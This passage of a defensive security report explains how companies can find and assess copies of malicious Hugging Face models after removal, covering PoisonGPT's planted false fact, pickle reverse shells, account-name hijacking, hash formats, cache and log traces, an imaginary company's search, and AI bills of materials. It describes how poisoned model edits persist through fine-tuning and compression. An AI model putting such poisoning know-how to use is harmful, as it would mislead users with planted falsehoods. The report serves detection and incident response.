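| Repository name | The file came from that address | Someone uploads the model under another name |
| Revision (commit hash) | The file came from one saved state of one repository | The owner saves any change, or someone uploads the files elsewhere |
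| File hash | The contents are identical | Anyone changes a single byte |

### A new name for the same model

Hugging Face disabled PoisonGPT's first repository, EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B. Huynh and Hardouin then added a note to their article telling readers who wanted to test the model to use mithril-security/gpt-j-6B. A company that searched its records for "EleuterAI" would miss every copy downloaded from the second repository.

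The commit history of Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023) has only two entries, both from July 2, 2023. This second copy was therefore probably online before Hugging Face disabled the first. The account also lists a model called falcon-7b-backdoor, last updated a day earlier, which a warning about PoisonGPT would not cover.

A revision's commit hash won't identify a copy uploaded from another account either. Git computes the hash from the state of the files, the previous commit, the author's details, the date and the message, and most of those change with the new upload. A matching commit hash is strong evidence that two people have the same files, but a different one doesn't show that the files differ.

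A file hash should work if Huynh and Hardouin uploaded identical files to both addresses. Only Hugging Face or someone with a copy from the first address can check this now, because the disabled repository no longer shows its files.

### A new model under the same name

A repository name can also pass to a new owner. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone can re-register the name of a deleted Hugging Face user or organization account. An attacker can then upload a malicious model to an address that other people's programs already use.

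If the original owner only deleted the account, programs that request the model by its old name fail with a "not found" error until the attacker takes over the name, so somebody may notice. The switch is harder to spot if the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the programs receive the attacker's model.

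Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered models whose original owners' accounts no longer existed. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, which gave them access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of public software projects that refer to names an attacker could claim. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models with abandoned names.

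If an advisory gave only the name of such a model, a company that had downloaded the genuine version years earlier might wipe machines for no reason. The download date would help the company work out which version it has, and the revision would confirm it, because the attacker's repository has a new history with new commit hashes. Unit 42 therefore advises developers to specify a commit in their programs. A program that requests the old commit should get an error from the attacker's repository instead of the attacker's files.

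Unit 42 doesn't discuss whether Hugging Face also lets new users register the names of accounts that it closes for abuse. If it does, a warning from 2024 could eventually point to an innocent user's model.

### What researchers published

Security companies often end a report with *indicators of compromise*, details such as hashes and addresses that defenders can search for in their systems. The reports on four of the best-known cases vary a lot in what they provide.

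| Report | Malicious repositories named | File hashes | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin on PoisonGPT | 2 | None | The altered fact |
| JFrog on goober2 | 3 | None | Two IP addresses, payload code |
| ReversingLabs on two reverse-shell models | 2 | 4 (SHA-1) | One IP address |
| HiddenLayer on privacy-filter | 7 | 6 (SHA-256) | Web and IP addresses, file paths, name of a scheduled task |

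A company could use JFrog's report to search its network logs for connections to the two addresses. This would find machines that had run the payload but not machines that had only stored the file.

A hash for goober2 would have only partly filled that gap. The related model star23/baller13 had the same payload with a different address and port, which is enough to give the two files different hashes. A rule that searches for their shared code would find both.

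ReversingLabs lists two hashes for each repository but no file names. Since the models were compressed archives with a pickle inside, one hash in each pair may be for the archive and the other for the pickle. If so, a program that hashes every file on a disk would match the pickle's hash only if someone had unpacked the archive there.

Only three of HiddenLayer's six hashes are for files in the repositories (two versions of `loader.py`, and `start.bat`). The other three are for files that the attacker's server delivered. One of these, `update.bat`, changed slightly over time, so its hash probably identifies only one version. A machine could therefore be infected without containing a file that matches any of the hashes.

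### Why one file has several hashes

Hugging Face's library names files in the local cache by hash, so a company might be able to check for a published hash without reading the files themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, files in the hub's separate storage for large files get a 64-character SHA-256 name, and files that git stores directly get a 40-character SHA-1 name.

The published hashes tend to be the wrong kind for searching the cache. ReversingLabs gives SHA-1 hashes for model files, which the cache normally names by SHA-256. HiddenLayer gives a SHA-256 hash for `loader.py`, a small script that the cache would normally name by SHA-1. A search for these hashes would find nothing, even if the malicious files were there.

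Even a published SHA-1 hash for a small script wouldn't normally match git's hash, because git adds a header to the file before hashing it. The header contains the word "blob", a space, the file's size in bytes and a null byte (a byte with the value zero), as Git's online book explains. The programming tutorial *git object model*, from thoughtbot, shows the difference with a 12-byte file that contains "hello world" and a line break. The table adds the file's SHA-256 hash for comparison.

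| Data | Method | Start of the hash |
|---|---|---|
| The file | SHA-1 | 22596363b3de |
| "blob 12", a null byte, then the file | SHA-1 | 3b18e512dba7 |
| The file | SHA-256 | a948904f2f0f |

Converting one of these hashes into another requires the file itself. The first two are easy to confuse because both have 40 characters, as does a commit hash.

When Hugging Face moves a large file to Xet, its newer storage system, the file keeps its SHA-256 hash and gets a separate one for Xet, according to the company's *Xet History & Overview*. An investigator who copies a hash from the hub needs to take the SHA-256.

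A security team can rely on file names in the cache if the advisory gives a SHA-256 hash and the hub kept the file in its large-file storage. It has to hash the files afresh if:

- the advisory gives a plain SHA-1 hash;
- the advisory gives a SHA-256 hash for a file that git stored directly;
- the cache is on a Windows machine that doesn't allow symbolic links (pointers from one file name to another), in which case the library keeps the files under their ordinary names;
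- the copy is outside the cache, for example in a cloned folder or a container image.

A file's size alone doesn't show which kind of name it has. A settings file in each repository determines which files go to the separate storage, often by extension, so even a 495-byte PyTorch file may have a SHA-256 name. If the team is unsure, it should hash the file.

Hashing everything takes a while but is practical. A computer that reads 500 megabytes a second would hash PoisonGPT's 24.2 gigabytes in about 48 seconds and ten terabytes of models in about five and a half hours. If an advisory gave each file's exact size, the team could skip files of any other size and finish much faster.

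Depending on its settings, git on Windows may also change a script's line endings when it copies a repository, which changes the script's hash but not how it works. The fake OpenAI model's instructions told users to clone the repository, so some Windows copies of `loader.py` might not match HiddenLayer's hash. Searching for distinctive text in the script, such as the function name `_verify_checksum_integrity`, would still find them.

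### Converted models

A company may have deleted the original file and kept only a model made from it. Whether that model is also dangerous depends on which part of the original was malicious.

Saving a model's weights in the safetensors format removes a pickle payload, because the new file has no place for executable instructions. But converting a pickle file usually means loading it first, which can run the payload. The company could end up with a harmless model while an attacker has access to the machine that converted it. A scan of the new file wouldn't reveal this, so the team also needs to know what the file was converted from and where.

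The two Mir2k models had a Windows program hidden after their weights. A tool that compressed one of them further would probably copy the chat template, including its command to unpack the program, but leave out the program itself.

Altered weights survive a change of format. More than a year after Mithril Security uploaded its copy of PoisonGPT as *gpt-j-6B*, an automated account called SFconvertbot proposed adding a safetensors version. The proposed files are 9.95, 9.93 and 4.32 gigabytes, the same sizes as the originals to the nearest ten megabytes. Their hashes must differ because the format changed, but the false fact about the moon landing is presumably still in the weights.

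Hugging Face's scanner had marked all three original weight files in Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* as "Safe", which is correct in the sense that they contain no harmful code.

### Whether an altered fact survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes some or all of a model's weights, so the resulting files no longer match the original's hashes. It might also erase a false fact by accident.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edits made with ROME, the editing method behind PoisonGPT, survive fine-tuning. They made 50 edits to the language model Llama3-8B, one at a time, and fine-tuned each edited model on a general collection of instructions and answers, after removing examples related to the edited facts. After fine-tuning, the models still gave the false answer for 37.4% of the edits. With only 50 edits, that figure could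 easily be off by ten percentage points.

Facts from the model's original training were much more durable. The fine-tuned models retained 82.4% of them, and nearly all of the loss happened during editing, before fine-tuning began.

When fine-tuning removed the false answer, it usually didn't restore the true one. In one example, Wen and Zhang edited an older model, GPT-2 XL, to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave "Apple" a probability of 99%. After two rounds of fine-tuning, its most likely answer was "Intel", and Microsoft wasn't among the top three. A company testing a possible descendant of PoisonGPT should therefore check that it answers "Neil Armstrong", because a model that has stopped answering "Yuri Gagarin" may now give a different wrong name.

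Edits to GPT-J, the model that PoisonGPT altered, seem to survive fine-tuning better than edits to some other models. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made 100 to 10,000 edits at once, then fine-tuned the edited models on reasoning questions. Their methods included MEMIT, which builds on ROME but spreads each edit over several layers. On one standard set of facts, fine-tuning reduced the edits' success rate by an average of 16% in GPT-J, compared with about 40% in Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL.

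The losses in GPT-J generally grew with the number of edits, and PoisonGPT had only one edit. In the test with 100 MEMIT edits, every edit that had worked in GPT-J still worked after the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights. When they instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, 95% still worked.

Neither study tested ROME on GPT-J, the combination used in PoisonGPT. Their results suggest that the chance of PoisonGPT's false fact surviving fine-tuning could be anywhere from about one in three to near certainty. That is too high for a company to assume that its own training has removed the false fact.

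Whether an edit survives also depends on which layers are trained. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last few of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edits in an early layer survived about as well as the model's original knowledge. An engineer who trained only the last layers to save computing power could therefore preserve an edit without knowing it.

Cheng and colleagues tried to remove unwanted edits by training only the edited layers. With 100 edits in Llama 2, this reduced the edits' success rate from 96% to 66%, and the model did worse on its new task than after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that knows it built on PoisonGPT would do better to download EleutherAI's original model and repeat the fine-tuning.

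### Whether it survives compression

People often *quantize* a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on a smaller computer. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined quantization with edits to Llama-3 8B. They made the edits in batches of 50 and reduced the weights from 16 bits to between 8 and 2.

Most MEMIT edits survived quantization to 4 bits, a common choice for home use. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.92 with the quantization method AWQ and at least 0.81 with another method, GPTQ, whether the researchers edited or compressed the model first. The steepest losses came between 4 bits and 2 bits.

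*Pruning*, which sets some weights to zero, was less predictable. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights with one pruning method, the score for MEMIT edits differed by 0.24 depending on whether they pruned or edited first.

They didn't test ROME or the quantization methods normally used for GGUF files. Still, a 4-bit version of PoisonGPT would probably keep its false fact, and its file would have a different hash from the original.

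### Tracing a model to its parent

Even without a matching name or hash, a model's weights can show where it came from. The simplest test compares two models weight by weight. By default, ROME changes a single matrix in GPT-J. According to Cheng and colleagues, that kind of matrix has 16,384 × 4,096 entries, or about 67 million. This is about 1.1% of GPT-J's six billion weights, so the other 98.9% of PoisonGPT's weights should be identical to those in EleutherAI's original. Two models trained separately would never match so closely.

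However, this test only shows that a model descends from GPT-J, which is also true of many harmless models. To connect it with PoisonGPT, a security team would have to examine the edited matrix. Suppose W is that matrix in the original, W′ is PoisonGPT's version and X is the version in the suspicious model. The team could then calculate:

s = Σ(X − W)(W′ − W) / Σ(W′ − W)²

The sums cover every entry in the matrix. The score *s* is 0 if X matches the original and 1 if it matches PoisonGPT's version. Fine-tuning adds other changes to X, but these affect the score only to the extent that they resemble the edit. Random changes 100 times as large as the edit overall would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because they mostly cancel out across 67 million entries.

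Real fine-tuning isn't random, so the error could be larger. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning and editing shifted a model's internal signals in almost unrelated directions, which is encouraging, but they didn't measure the weights. Someone would need to try the test on real descendants of PoisonGPT before relying on it. Its main advantage is that it might identify a descendant that no longer gives the false answer.

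The test also requires a copy of the edited model, which a company often won't have. General performance is no substitute for the test, because edits can leave it almost unchanged. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 17.80 to 17.90.

### What a usable advisory would contain

An advisory should let a security team find exact copies of a malicious model, recognize changed ones and decide what to do with each. The table lists the fields this requires and what is available for two of the cases, privacy-filter (from HiddenLayer's advisory) and PoisonGPT (from Huynh and Hardouin's article and repository).

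| Field | privacy-filter | PoisonGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Every known repository name | Seven names | Two names |
| Full commit hashes and dates of the harmful revisions | Dates only | A date and a short commit hash, 0ea3afb, for the second repository |
| Name and exact size of each harmful file | Names, but no sizes for the files in the repositories | Names and rounded sizes |
| SHA-256 hash of each file | Yes | Not in the article |
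| Git's SHA-1 hash of each small file | No | Unnecessary for the weight files |
| What triggers the harm | Running the scripts on Windows | Asking who first landed on the moon |
| Traces on machines and networks | Yes | None expected |
| Known conversions and the original model | No conversions listed; imitates OpenAI's Privacy Filter | A safetensors version; GPT-J-6B |
| A test for changed copies | None, but the script has distinctive text | The moon question and its correct answer |
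| What to do | Wipe the machine and replace passwords | No advice found |
| Date of the last update | May 8, 2026 | None found |

The advisory should also specify which files are harmful, because a malicious repository can contain harmless ones. PoisonGPT's weights are in three files, and the edited matrix takes up only about 270 megabytes, so two of the files probably contain only EleutherAI's original weights. An advisory that listed the hashes of all three could cause a false alarm at a company that had saved the genuine model in the same three pieces.

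A researcher who already has the files can fill in most of these fields with little work. The command `git hash-object` calculates the SHA-1 hash that the cache uses, and the full commit hash is in the repository's history. The researcher should copy the history before reporting the model, since the history may disappear when Hugging Face removes the repository.

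## Records that show a copy was downloaded or kept

A company can act on an advisory only if it has evidence of what it downloaded or kept to compare it with. Some of this evidence consists of *traces*, which a download leaves as a side effect, such as a folder name or a line in a settings file. A trace lasts until somebody deletes it, which may be minutes or years later. Other evidence is in *logs*, which somebody keeps on purpose, usually for a set time.

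If a download log covers every machine for the whole period when a model was online, and the model doesn't appear in it, nobody at the company downloaded the model. Failing to find traces of the model is much weaker evidence, because an engineer may have downloaded it, run it and deleted the files the same afternoon.

### The local cache

Most downloads through Hugging Face's Python library go into the local cache. Hugging Face has published the cache's layout so that other programs can use it, and several do, including llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. A search of the cache can therefore find models downloaded by several programs, but Ollama and others keep models in their own folders, which need separate searches.

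Each repository has its own folder in the cache. If someone had downloaded Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the fake OpenAI model, with the library, the cache would contain:

```
models--Open-OSS--privacy-filter/
    refs/main             commit hash of the latest revision fetched
    blobs/                file contents, under names made from hashes
    snapshots/<commit>/   original file names, pointing to the blobs
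```

A security team can find a model's cache folder by name without opening any files. Its `snapshots` folder contains one folder for each revision on the machine. When the owner changes a model and the user downloads it again, the library updates `refs/main` but keeps the earlier snapshot. The cache can therefore show that a machine once fetched a malicious revision, even if it has since fetched a clean one.

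A fourth folder, `.no_exist`, can help show whether anyone tried to load the model. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, programs such as Transformers look for optional files when they load a model, and `huggingface_hub` saves an empty file for each one that the hub doesn't have. Someone who only downloaded the repository would probably leave no such files.

The `huggingface_hub` library doesn't delete cached files automatically, so a copy can stay on disk for years. But engineers clear the cache when their disks fill up. Hugging Face's guide to its command-line tool gives a one-line command that deletes every repository nobody has opened for more than a year. Another command, `hf cache prune`, deletes revisions that no branch or tag points to. This could remove a malicious revision and leave the clean one that replaced it.

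Lock files may survive even then. While downloading a file, the library creates a lock file in a separate `.locks` folder, under the repository's name and the file's hash. Hugging Face's description of how a cached model is deleted doesn't mention this folder, so it's worth checking, although an empty folder doesn't rule out a download.

Users can move the cache by setting `HF_HOME` or `HF_HUB_CACHE`, and large companies often put it on a shared disk. Investigators should therefore search for the folder name everywhere, not just in users' home directories.

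On Windows machines without symbolic link support, the `huggingface_hub` library stores files directly in `snapshots` instead of `blobs`. The folder names include the repository and revision, so searching by name still works.

The command `hf cache ls` lists each cached model with its size and the dates it was last opened and last changed. If a model was last opened weeks after it was downloaded, somebody was probably using it, but a backup program or virus scanner can also update the last-opened date.

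Since July 2026, the library has saved a repository's complete file list in a cache folder called `trees` when someone downloads the whole repository, according to Hugging Face's *[v1.22.0] Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI*. The list includes sizes and hashes, even for files the user chose not to download. Because the hub's own file list seems to disappear when the hub disables a repository, a victim's machine might now have the best surviving copy of the list. The fake OpenAI model appeared in May, before the library kept this record.

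### Checking the cache after a removal

The `hf cache verify` command in Hugging Face's command-line tool stops working once the repository is gone. In Hugging Face's code, the command finds the local files, requests the repository's file list from the hub and compares the two, with no fallback if the hub returns an error.

The command wouldn't have detected the attack before the removal either. hanouticelina (2025), the developer who proposed it, described it as checking cached files against their checksums (hashes) on the hub. This check finds damaged downloads, but an exact copy of a malicious file would pass it with the message "All checksums match."

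Downloading the model again is also a misleading test of whether it is still online. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*, the function that downloads whole repositories falls back on cached files, so the download may appear to succeed even after the model has been removed.

### Downloads to a chosen folder

A user can have the library download files to a particular folder, such as `projects/filter`. The library then doesn't use the central cache, so `hf cache ls` won't list the model. It still creates a hidden `.cache/huggingface` folder next to the files, with a small metadata file for each download.

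In the library's source code, Hugging Face (2024) shows what a metadata file contains. Its name includes the downloaded file's name, and it has three lines:

1. the commit hash of the revision;
2. the *etag*, which is the same hash that the cache uses as a file name;
3. the time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The example, 1712656091.123, is 9:48 a.m. UTC on April 9, 2024.

The metadata doesn't include the repository's name. A commit hash normally identifies a revision only if the team knows which repository it belongs to, and the team can't look through the history of a repository that the hub has removed. HiddenLayer's advisory on the fake OpenAI model has no commit hashes or git hashes, so a team that found the metadata would still have to hash the scripts or search their text.

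If an engineer deletes `loader.py` but leaves the hidden metadata folder, the file's name and download time are still there. However, Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* says users can safely delete this folder after the download, and someone who copies only the visible files to another machine will leave it behind.

### Git clones

Cloning a repository with git creates an ordinary folder instead of using Hugging Face's cache. Inside is a hidden `.git` folder, where a file called `config` records the address the files came from. This address is more useful for tracing a model than the library's metadata because it includes the repository's name.

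The `.git` folder also contains the commit hash and usually a record of when the user made the clone. By default, git's routine cleanup deletes that record after about 90 days but keeps the address. The folder also holds a compressed copy of each file in the repository's history, so `loader.py` may still be there after a user deletes the visible copy. A tool that hashes every file on the disk would miss this copy because it is compressed.

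An engineer can destroy all this evidence without meaning to, for example by deleting `.git` to save space or sending a colleague only the visible files. The engineer's command history may still contain the `git clone` command, but the history holds a limited number of commands, and a busy engineer can fill it in weeks.

### Records inside a company

A proxy repository, a company server between staff and the hub, can keep both a copy of the model and a log of requests. JFrog's Artifactory requires users to log in, so its administrators should be able to connect a download with an account. JFrog's download command can also record each file's name and its SHA-1, MD5 and SHA-256 hashes, but only if the engineer gives the job a build name and number. Investigators could then check the record against almost any hash in an advisory.

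The proxy repository records only the traffic that goes through it. Hugging Face's library uses the proxy if somebody has changed a setting on the machine, but `git clone` ignores that setting and connects to the address the user typed. Someone who followed the fake OpenAI model's instructions would have cloned it directly from Hugging Face, unless the company blocked direct connections.

Many companies also send all staff web traffic through a *web proxy*. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can log that a laptop contacted Hugging Face and how much data it received, but not which model it downloaded. In a company where 50 people use the site every day, such a log is nearly useless. Some companies decrypt the traffic at the proxy, so their logs can include the full web address, which contains the repository's name.

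The form of the address depends on how the user downloaded the model. Hugging Face's library puts `/resolve/` after the repository's name, while git uses addresses that end in `git-upload-pack`. A search for `/resolve/` would miss every clone, so the team should search for the repository's name alone. Large files often come from a separate delivery server, whose addresses may not include the name.

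DNS logs record each time a machine looks up the numerical address of a domain. They are very useful for finding contact with an attacker's server, but they also can't show which Hugging Face model a machine requested. Neither type of log covers a laptop on home Wi-Fi unless its traffic still goes through the company's network.

Endpoint security software runs on each machine, including when it is used at home, and records the programs that start, the commands that started them and their network connections. If someone downloads a model with `git clone` or `hf download`, the recorded command normally includes the model's name. If an engineer runs `python train.py` and the script downloads the model, the recorded command may show only the script's name.

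Container images can hold forgotten copies of a model. An image consists of layers, and a file deleted in a later layer stays in the earlier one, so the team has to search each layer separately. If a container downloads its model at startup, the copy is usually lost when the container is deleted.

Some companies have a *model registry*, an internal catalogue of the models they have trained or approved. It can link a product to the model inside it. People add entries only after choosing a model, so the registry won't list the candidates that an engineer tried and rejected.

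Build servers are the hardest machines to search because many exist for only a few minutes, but their output often survives in a build log. Hugging Face's `hf download` command always prints the path to the downloaded files on its last line. For a cached model, that path contains the repository's name and the full commit hash, so an investigator can identify the exact revision even after the server is gone. A Python program that downloads the model without this command may print much less.

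### Records at the hub

Paying organizations can read an audit log of their members' actions on Hugging Face, but the log does not record model downloads. Hugging Face's *Audit Logs* lists every type of event the log covers, including new members, changed access tokens, deleted repositories and updated payment methods. Each entry gives the person, the time, a location and an anonymized IP address.

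Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page that shows an organization's administrators how many bytes each member has downloaded and the date of the member's last download. The page doesn't show which repositories, revisions or files they downloaded. Hugging Face keeps the underlying usage data for 90 days.

These figures could occasionally help. A sudden increase of 24.2 gigabytes on the organization's daily graph would be consistent with a download of PoisonGPT, the model with the altered fact about the moon landing, but also with downloads of many harmless models. A script of a few kilobytes would be too small to see on the graph, and it may not be counted at all, because the page covers only traffic through the network of servers that delivers Hugging Face's files. The page also can't link an anonymous download to a member.

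The request logs that Hugging Face sells to publishers cover the publisher's own models, so they don't help a company that downloaded somebody else's.

| Record | What it shows | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local cache | Repository, revision, files, dates | User's machine | Until deletion | Clearing the cache; other download methods |
| Metadata in a chosen folder | File names, commit hash, etag, time | User's machine | Until deletion | Deleting the hidden folder |
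| Git clone | Repository address, revision, often the time | User's machine | Until deletion; about 90 days for the time | Deleting `.git`; copying only the visible files |
| Proxy repository log | Model, time, usually the account | Company | Company's choice | Direct downloads from the hub |
| Web proxy log | Domain, and the repository if decrypted | Company | Company's choice | Encryption; home networks |
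| DNS log | Domains that machines looked up | Company | Company's choice | Home networks |
| Endpoint records | Programs, commands, connections | Company or its supplier | Set by settings or contract | Machines without the software |
| Container image | The files themselves | Company | Until deletion | Downloading the model at startup |
| Model registry | Chosen models, sometimes their source | Company | Until deletion | Models nobody registered |
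| Build log | Often the repository and revision | Company | Company's choice | Programs that print little |
| Hub audit log | Changes to accounts and repositories | Hugging Face | Not specified | Downloads are not among its events |
| Download Analytics | Bytes and last download date per member | Hugging Face | 90 days | No repository names; anonymous downloads |

### Searching 400 machines

Suppose a logistics company called Calder has 290 Windows laptops, 70 Macs and 40 Linux servers. It decrypts and logs web traffic from its office network. It keeps these web logs and its DNS logs for 90 days, and its endpoint records for 30 days. On Monday, May 11, 2026, its security team reads HiddenLayer's advisory about Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

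The team first has to choose a starting date. A checklist for this case from the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) suggests looking for scheduled tasks from an 18-hour window around the attack. That would miss the six related repositories from the anthfu account, which had been online since April 24. Calder therefore searches for all seven repository names from April 24 onward.

1. The team searches every disk for the seven folder names that the cache would use. It finds one, on a Linux server for training models.
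2. It searches the `config` file in every `.git` folder for the seven repository names, and finds clones on an analyst's Windows laptop and a designer's Mac.
3. It hashes every `loader.py` and `start.bat` and searches the scripts for the function name `_verify_checksum_integrity`. This finds a copy on a trainee's Windows laptop. The analyst had shared the folder without `.git`.
4. It searches the decrypted web logs for the names. They show the downloads it already knows about, plus one by a sales engineer's Windows laptop, which no longer has a copy.

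Searching only the cache would have found just one of the four copies and would also have missed the sales engineer's laptop. Such misses were likely because the attacker had instructed people to clone the repository.

The team also has to count the machines it couldn't search. If 12 laptops are switched off, the result covers only 388 of the 400 machines, and the search should run on the other 12 when they reconnect. Container images, backups and the company's proxy repository need their own searches, because a program that checks laptops won't open them.

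### Deciding whether the script ran

Calder now has five exposed machines. To find out which are compromised, it can follow the steps of the attack in order and check how far the attack got on each machine.

On any operating system, the script first contacted JSON Keeper, the text-sharing site that held the attacker's command. Programmers use the site for ordinary work, so a DNS lookup proves little, but Calder's decrypted logs can show a request for the attacker's exact page. Some programs fail when a proxy decrypts their traffic because they don't trust its certificate. The attacker's script had switched off certificate checks, so it would probably have connected anyway, leaving the page's full address in the log.

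On Windows, the command then downloaded `update.bat` from eth-fastscan, a domain that imitated a blockchain service. A logistics company has no good reason to contact that domain, so any contact from a Windows machine is strong evidence that the script ran there. Endpoint records might also show Python starting PowerShell. HiddenLayer notes that investigators can look for `update.bat` in the list of running programs, because the attacker opened it in a way that kept its command window open.

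The next steps left few traces. The attack's scheduled task, named MicrosoftEdgeUpdateTaskCore followed by eight letters or digits, existed for only a few seconds. A second script, `runner.ps1`, removed the exception from Microsoft Defender and then deleted itself. Checking the machine's current tasks and settings a few days later would therefore show nothing wrong, even if the theft had succeeded. Endpoint records of the task's creation would be much better evidence.

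The password stealer also tried to disable two Windows features that security software uses to watch programs. This could leave a gap in the endpoint records. The PowerShell and `update.bat` steps came earlier, so their records should be intact, and the malware couldn't alter logs on the company's web proxy.

In HiddenLayer's test, the stealer sent its data to a domain called recargapopular. A large upload to that domain means the theft probably worked. The theft may have worked even without one, because later victims may have received different malware.

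Tech Jack Solutions also recommends looking for programs from Hugging Face written in Rust, the stealer's programming language. That search would probably find nothing, since the stealer came from the eth-fastscan domain. Its advice to check for connections to JSON Keeper and for PowerShell started by an unusual program is more useful.

Calder finds the following:

| Machine | Evidence of a copy | Evidence that the script ran |
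|---|---|---|
| Training server (Linux) | Cache folder | None |
| Analyst's laptop (Windows) | Git clone | Contact with all three sites |
| Designer's Mac | Git clone | The attacker's JSON Keeper page only |
| Trainee's laptop (Windows) | Script on disk | None in complete endpoint records |
| Sales engineer's laptop (Windows) | Web proxy log | `update.bat` in endpoint records |

The analyst's and sales engineer's laptops are the serious cases. Calder should wipe both and replace every password and key they held, working from clean machines. The designer ran the script, but the harmful step doesn't work on a Mac, so deleting the clone is probably enough. Deleting the server's copy should also be enough.

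Whether to wipe the trainee's laptop is a matter of judgment. The endpoint records go back to April 11, before any of the seven repositories appeared, and contain no sign that anyone ran the script. If the software was working the whole time, this is good evidence that the laptop is safe. Wiping it anyway would take perhaps half a day of the trainee's time, which a cautious company might accept.

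### If the warning comes four months late

Now suppose Calder first hears about the attack on September 11. Its web and DNS logs go back only to June 13, and its endpoint records only to August 12. Every log entry from the attack is gone, and so is Hugging Face's usage data from May, which wouldn't have included the model's name anyway.

If nobody has cleaned up or replaced the machines, the team will still find the server's cache folder, the two clones and the trainee's copy on disk. It won't be able to identify the sales engineer's laptop, because the only evidence pointing to it was in logs.

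| Machine | Decision on May 11 | Decision on September 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Training server | Delete the copy | Delete the copy |
| Analyst's laptop | Wipe and replace passwords | Wipe and replace passwords |
| Designer's Mac | Delete the copy | Delete the copy |
| Trainee's laptop | Delete the copy | Wipe and replace passwords |
| Sales engineer's laptop | Wipe and replace passwords | None, because the search misses it |

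The analyst's and the trainee's laptops both run Windows and contain the script. Without a record of whether anyone ran it, Calder can no longer tell in September which of the two was compromised. The safe choice is to treat both as compromised, so the trainee loses half a day unnecessarily. Overlooking the sales engineer's laptop is the worse mistake, because passwords stolen from it may still work.

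The team could still recover some evidence. A backup from May might contain the sales engineer's deleted clone, and `update.bat` might still be in the analyst's temporary folder. Staff may have shared a link to the model in chat, and companies often keep chat messages longer than security logs. Sign-in records for email and cloud accounts might show somebody using a stolen password from an unfamiliar place. But those records expire too, and the attacker has had four months, so records of early sign-ins may be gone.

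Calder should also ask its staff. An engineer who followed written instructions, saw what looked like training output and got no working model might well remember it.

Keeping every log for a year would be expensive, but Calder could keep a small extract with the machine, the time and the repository's name for each request to Hugging Face. If each of its 400 machines made 50 such requests a day and each line took 200 bytes, a year's extract would take up about 1.5 gigabytes. With it, Calder would have found the sales engineer's laptop in September. The extract would also be a year-long record of which models each employee had tried, so the company should limit who can read it. Calder would also need to keep its DNS logs or endpoint records for longer to find out whether the script had run.

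## Whether an AI bill of materials would have found the copies

An *AI bill of materials* (AI BOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the parts of an ordinary program. The policy memo *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) lists rapid response to newly discovered problems among the main purposes of an AI BOM.

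If an engineer at Calder, the imaginary logistics company, downloads five models and builds a chatbot with one of them, a complete download log will list all five, but the chatbot's AI BOM will list only that one. However, Calder can keep the AI BOM for as long as it runs the chatbot, while it deletes its web logs after 90 days.

### What an entry contains

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Suppose Calder had built its chatbot on Mithril Security's copy of PoisonGPT, the model with the false fact about the moon landing. A short CycloneDX entry for the model might look like this, with angle brackets where the hashes would go:

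```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "gpt-j-6B",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/mithril-security/gpt-j-6B@<commit hash>",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<file hash>" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{ "type": "machine-learning-model",
                    "name": "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B" }]
  },
  "properties": [{ "name": "calder:runs-on",
                   "value": "customer website chatbot" }]
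}
```

PoisonGPT's weights are in three files, so a full entry would give a hash for each. If Calder had fine-tuned the model, the main entry would describe Calder's version and list Mithril Security's copy as its ancestor.

The `purl` (package URL) is the most useful field to search because it includes the account that published the model and the revision. The `name` field is nearly useless by itself because EleutherAI's genuine model has the same name.

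The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends about 50 elements for an AI bill of materials. These cover most of the information needed to search for copies, but not where the system runs.

| Field in the entry | What a search learns from it | In the G7 guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| `purl` | Repository and revision | Yes, though the commit hash is optional |
| `hashes` | Whether a file is identical to the malicious one | Yes |
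| `pedigree` | The parent model | Yes, as a dependency or in the model's description |
| `properties` | Which of the company's systems to check | The system's name, but not its location |

### What has to be true for a search to work

The case for using AI BOMs to find removed models depends on four premises:

1. The model was part of a system that had an AI BOM.
2. The entry was complete and up to date.
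3. The warning gave an identifier that was also in the entry.
4. Someone could search all the company's entries.

Most of the best-known malicious uploads were unlikely to become part of a system. The two models that ReversingLabs found wouldn't open normally in PyTorch, so an engineer would have had trouble building anything with them. The reverse shell in baller423/goober2 connected to the attacker the first time someone loaded the model, and an engineer who then rejected the model would have had no reason to record it. Open-OSS/privacy-filter did its harm through a script that people ran once. PoisonGPT is the exception. It works normally on most subjects, so a company could have built a product on it and used it for years.

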